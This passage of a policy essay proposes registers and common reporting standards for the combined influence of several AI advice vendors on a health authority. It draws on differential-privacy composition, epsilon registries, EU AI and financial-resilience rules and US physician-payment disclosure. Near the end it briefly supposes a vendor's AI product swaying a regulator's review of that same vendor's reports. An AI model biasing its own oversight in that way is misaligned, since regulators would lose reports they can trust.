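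Doctors compare doses of different opioids by using standard factors to convert them into equivalent doses of morphine. A milligram of oxycodone taken by mouth counts as 1.5 milligrams of morphine, and a milligram of hydrocodone counts as one. If one doctor prescribes 40 milligrams of oxycodone a day and another prescribes 30 milligrams of hydrocodone, the total is equivalent to 60 + 30 = 90 milligrams of morphine a day.

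Influence has no table of conversion factors. The ε of a message depends on the baseline it is measured against, so two honest vendors with different baselines could enter different amounts in the ledger for the same words. By contrast, a €300 gambling deposit is €300 whichever operator receives it and whatever the player would otherwise have done, and both the player and the operator have a record of the payment.

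Even the gambling and prescription ledgers record only a proxy for the harm they are meant to prevent. A €1,000 deposit may be harmless to one player and ruinous to another, and the same dose can affect two patients differently. The vendors could likewise start with something easy to count, such as the number of recommendations each makes on a purchase. Everyone could agree on that total, but it would give a routine reminder about delivery dates the same weight as the recommendation that decided the contract.

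## Common standards and legal duties

Without a table of conversion factors like the one for opioids, AI vendors' reports of their influence can be added up only if they match in five respects:

| What must match | Reports that do not match |
|---|---|
| Measure | one vendor reports ε, another reports total variation |
| Unit | one limit covers each message, another covers each decision |
| Baseline | one vendor compares its advice with last year's product, another with a competent human adviser |
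| Period | one budget covers a quarter, another a year |
| Audit method | one vendor proves its limit, another estimates its influence from a sample |

Suppose vendor A reports a limit of ε = 0.1 for each message, and vendor B reports a limit of 5 percentage points for each decision. These limits cannot be added directly because they measure different things. An accountant can convert vendor A's figure, but only if the number of messages is known. One message with parameter ε can change the probability of any outcome by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 5 points for ε = 0.1. If vendor A sends one message about blood-pressure monitors, the two vendors together can change the probability of any purchasing outcome by at most 10 points. If it sends 30, the optimal composition theorem gives a limit of about 21 points for vendor A and 26 for both vendors, although vendor A's reported limit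 is the same. Vendor B's figure cannot be converted into any finite ε, because a limit of 5 points permits outcomes that were impossible at the baseline.

Differences in audit method are harder to fix. Kifer and colleagues explain that outside tests can show that a system violates a differential privacy guarantee but generally cannot show that it satisfies one, because the guarantee must hold for every dataset and output. Tests of advice have the same limitation. If a vendor departs sharply from its baseline on one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random questions will miss it about 90% of the time. The largest influence found in a test is therefore only a lower bound on what the vendor could exert, and adding it to another vendor's proven upper bound gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the total.

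### How privacy researchers have tried to standardise

Even a single organisation can publish incompatible figures. Küchler and colleagues give the example of Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia and publishes statistics on both viewing and editing. It defines users differently in the two sets and uses different time scales and geographic groups, so their combined privacy risk is difficult or impossible to assess.

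The 2023 draft of NIST's guidelines on differential privacy, by Near and colleagues, shows how much the protection depends on the unit it applies to. In their example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes sold in October. Protecting each purchase hides any one latte but may still reveal whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, so hiding the whole habit requires making the customer the unit. A vendor's limit per message has the same weakness as protecting each purchase, because it doesn't limit the combined effect of many messages.

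The same guarantee can also appear under different numbers. One variant of differential privacy uses a parameter called ρ (rho), which converts to the usual form once someone has chosen δ, the small term that allows the bound to fail:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With ρ = 0.1, ε is about 1.5 if δ is 0.01 and 4.4 if δ is 10⁻²⁰. Near and colleagues recommend a δ of 10⁻⁵ in most cases, and tell organisations to publish the original parameters as well. The original parameters also give better totals, because values of ρ simply add. Two releases with ρ = 0.1 have a total ρ of 0.2, which gives an ε of about 3.2 when δ is 10⁻⁵. Adding their separate ε values, about 2.25 each, would give 4.5.

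Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, consider the two numbers usually used to report privacy guarantees in machine learning, ε and δ, incomplete and potentially misleading. They propose using Gaussian differential privacy instead, which has a single number, μ (mu). An attacker trying to learn whether a person is in the data can do no better than someone trying to tell apart two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are μ apart. The combined μ of several releases is the square root of the sum of their squared μ values, so three releases at 0.5 come to about 0.87.

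When NIST published the final guidelines in March 2025, it said they would help organisations judge vendors' claims, such as a promise that software makes re-identification impossible. The draft includes a warning about other releases from the same data, but no method for calculating the combined risk. Its example is an organisation that publishes both exact summary figures and detailed noisy statistics from the same data. The noise does not reduce the risk from the exact figures, so Near and colleagues advise assessing that risk separately. But that organisation knows about both releases, unlike two hospitals that publish independently.

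### Public registers of ε

In *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) proposed a public register of the ε values that organisations use. In 2016 they had interviewed 11 people at the seven organisations they knew to be using differential privacy, and found no agreement on how to choose ε. One organisation was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year. Another had an overall budget of 0.1, which the interviewee called an arbitrary choice.

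Their Epsilon Registry would require an organisation to disclose seven things about each dataset:

1. The ways in which information about one person could reach someone else.
2. The unit of protection, such as one film or a person's whole viewing history.
3. The ε for each unit.
4. The burn rate, which is the privacy loss per person over a given time.
5. The total loss at which the organisation stops using the data.
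6. The variant of differential privacy.
7. The reasons for these choices.

A register of AI influence would also benefit from listing the burn rate and the stopping point, which would show how fast a vendor uses its budget and whether it ever stops. Dwork and colleagues doubted that companies would disclose all this voluntarily, so they argued for a disclosure law.

The successors so far are voluntary. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register hosted by NIST, with three levels of detail. The first gives basic facts such as the publisher and the intended use, the second adds ε and the unit of privacy, and the third adds the accounting method and the reasons. OpenDP, an open-source project, already has a register online. A February 2026 presentation, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, lists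 building norms among practitioners as one of the NIST project's aims.

Neither the seven disclosures nor the fields in the NIST draft cover what other organisations have published about the same people. The closest is a field for the publisher's own plans to release more from the same data. Someone could search for all the health data from one region but would not know whether to add the epsilons, because the entries do not show whether the datasets include the same people.

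Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, had 16 practitioners try a prototype registry of 21 real deployments. One participant would have aimed for parameters in the top 5% or 10%, so a registry might encourage organisations to compete on privacy. But others warned that people would copy whatever was popular, even if it was a poor choice. Some feared that critics or regulators would use an entry against the organisation, or that the entry would reveal that it was collecting sensitive data. AI vendors would probably have similar fears about publishing how much a customer relies on them.

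Experts agree more on what to report than on what counts as a good figure. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts, who agreed that ε, δ and the unit of privacy were vital but did not always agree on normal ranges. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, say policymakers should also estimate what an attacker could already guess, because ε describes only a relative change. An influence register would need to include the baseline probability for the same reason.

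### What the EU's AI code covers

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that follows the code must always assess its model for four risks, including harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment.

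These duties apply to each provider separately. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to keeping the "systemic risks stemming from their models" at an acceptable level. This wording does not make anyone responsible for the combined effect of several companies' models on one institution. A developer could try to account for other companies' models in its assessment, but it would not know which of them the health authority uses.

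Much of the authority's problem is outside the code. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of AI models, not providers of AI systems, so a vendor that builds a bid-scoring tool on another company's model would not normally have duties under it. The AI Act also reserves the term "systemic risk" for harms that can spread on a large scale, and one purchase of blood-pressure monitors is too small to qualify. The code's definition of harmful manipulation concerns strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and such distortion would be hard to establish if vendor A's summary was only slightly too generous to some trials.

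### A register of technology suppliers

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for digital services. The register's standard form identifies each supplier, the service and the business function that depends on it. If the function is critical or important, the register also lists the main subcontractors behind the service and states how hard the supplier would be to replace. Firms report to their supervisor at least once a year and must provide the full register on request.

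Before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function, a firm also has to assess concentration by considering whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already has several such contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected suppliers. It then has to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using a different supplier.

A similar register would show the health authority which departments use which vendors. If it treated model developers as subcontractors, it would also show whether vendors A and B depend on the same model. A regulator could combine the registers of many authorities to find any model that advises most of them. European supervisors did something similar in finance in November 2025, when they named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the sector, partly based on firms' registers. Those suppliers are now under direct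 EU oversight.

However, the Act is meant to protect firms from outages and cyberattacks, so its register does not record how far a supplier changes decisions. Reducing concentration can also increase the possible total influence. If the authority replaces one vendor with a limit of ε = 0.5 with three that each have the same limit, it depends less on any one of them, but the combined limit rises to 1.5.

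### A public record of payments to doctors

The US has a public record of industry influence on doctors, organised by recipient. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give doctors, from consulting fees to lunches. The government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments, where anyone can look up a doctor and see the total from all companies. Doctors have 45 days to review the entries and dispute errors before publication. Companies that fail to report face fines.

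The law originally exempted gifts worth less than $10 from reporting, unless one company's gifts to the same doctor came to more than $100 in a year. Both amounts now rise with inflation. This exemption has the same flaw as separate influence budgets, because it sets no limit on the combined total from all companies. Under the original amounts, ten companies could each have bought a doctor ten $9 lunches in a year, worth $900 in total, without having to report any of them.

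Evidence on the effects of disclosure is mixed. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda studied an earlier disclosure law in Massachusetts by comparing doctors near the state border with those just across it. They found that the law reduced prescriptions in all three classes of drug they examined. Massachusetts also restricted some gifts to doctors at about the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole fall. The same researchers found that the national law reduced payments by only about 2% on average.

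Patients seem to make little use of the database. In a national survey by Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues, about 65% of the patients whose doctors could be identified had recently seen a doctor who received industry payments. Only 5% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had received any.

The database has been more useful to researchers. Colette DeJong and colleagues linked it to prescriptions under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Doctors who had accepted even one meal, typically worth less than $20, from a drug's maker prescribed that drug more often than doctors who had accepted none. The meals may not have caused the difference, since companies may invite doctors who already favour their products. Still, a similar record for AI advice would let researchers compare the decisions of institutions that use different vendors.

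Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The health authority might therefore make its staff's decisions worse if it merely told them that a vendor had a partnership with a manufacturer.

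### Objections to shared reporting

Competition law could prevent vendors from sharing reports with each other. EU and US law both prohibit agreements between rivals that restrict competition, and exchanges of current data about customers or sales can break these rules. An agreement between vendors to stop giving advice once their combined influence reached a limit could be even riskier, because it would resemble an agreement to restrict supply.

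Reporting to a neutral intermediary would reduce the risk but not remove it. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that competing landlords were sharing confidential data through the software. Until 2023, US guidance treated some surveys of healthcare prices and costs as safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure covered at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of it. An authority with three vendors could not have met the five-provider minimum.

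The simplest solution is for each vendor to report only to the authority, which sets the limit in its own contracts. The vendors then make no agreement with each other and do not see each other's figures.

Vendors may also want to keep some information confidential, such as which model they use or how an update changed their advice. The law could, for example, let the authority see everything, the regulator see the register, and the public see only the vendors' names and the totals. Of the two existing records, financial firms' registers go to supervisors, while the record of payments to doctors is public.

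Weak measurement is a more serious problem. Dwork and colleagues warn of "privacy theatre", in which an organisation uses differential privacy with so large an ε that it offers little or no protection. A legal limit on influence could also offer little protection if vendors chose whichever baseline made their influence look smallest. The law could start with facts an auditor can check, as financial firms' registers and Open Payments do, and add estimates of influence once a baseline was agreed. Until then, it would make more sense to fine vendors for missing or false entries than for exceeding a limit.

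The regulator might also use AI products from the vendors it supervises. If its staff asked vendor A's product to review vendor A's reports, the product could affect the outcome. This is a realistic concern, since US federal agencies can already use several developers' models through USAi. The regulator doesn't need AI to add up a register, and its staff could make harder judgements, such as whether a baseline is reasonable, without AI. It could also publish a register of its own vendors and let a separate audit office check it.

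### Duties on vendors and duties on institutions

A law could place the main duty on vendors, as the Sunshine Act does with drug companies, or on the institution, as the Resilience Act does with financial firms.

| | Duty on vendors | Duty on institutions |
|---|---|---|
| What they know | their models, their baselines and their other customers | which vendors they use and what they decided |
| What they may not know | other vendors' advice and what staff did with their own | which models the vendors use and whom else they advise |
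| Reason to report badly | to make their influence look small | to save staff time or hide unapproved tools |
| Number to supervise | probably fewer | potentially thousands |

A duty on vendors alone would be easier to enforce because there are fewer vendors than institutions, but each vendor could comply without anyone calculating the vendors' combined influence. If the duty fell only on institutions, they would have to calculate that influence without information that only the vendors have.

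The Resilience Act is a possible model for combining the two. A financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal obligations even when it buys in a service, and its contracts for critical or important functions must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A law on AI advice could similarly make the health authority responsible for the total and require vendors to supply their figures in a common format. Each vendor would name its underlying model, state its baseline, count its messages and disclose any work for bidders or for agencies that write guidelines. If the law exempted minor uses to save paperwork, the threshold should apply to the vendors' combined use, so that ten vendors could not each stay just below it.

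With reports from both the vendors and the authority, an auditor could also look for advice that the authority had not logged. If vendor A reported 400 answers to the authority's staff and the authority's gateway had logged only 310, the other 90 must have reached staff some other way, perhaps through an account that one department had opened itself. This check would not find advice from personal assistants, because their vendors often have no way to know where a user works.
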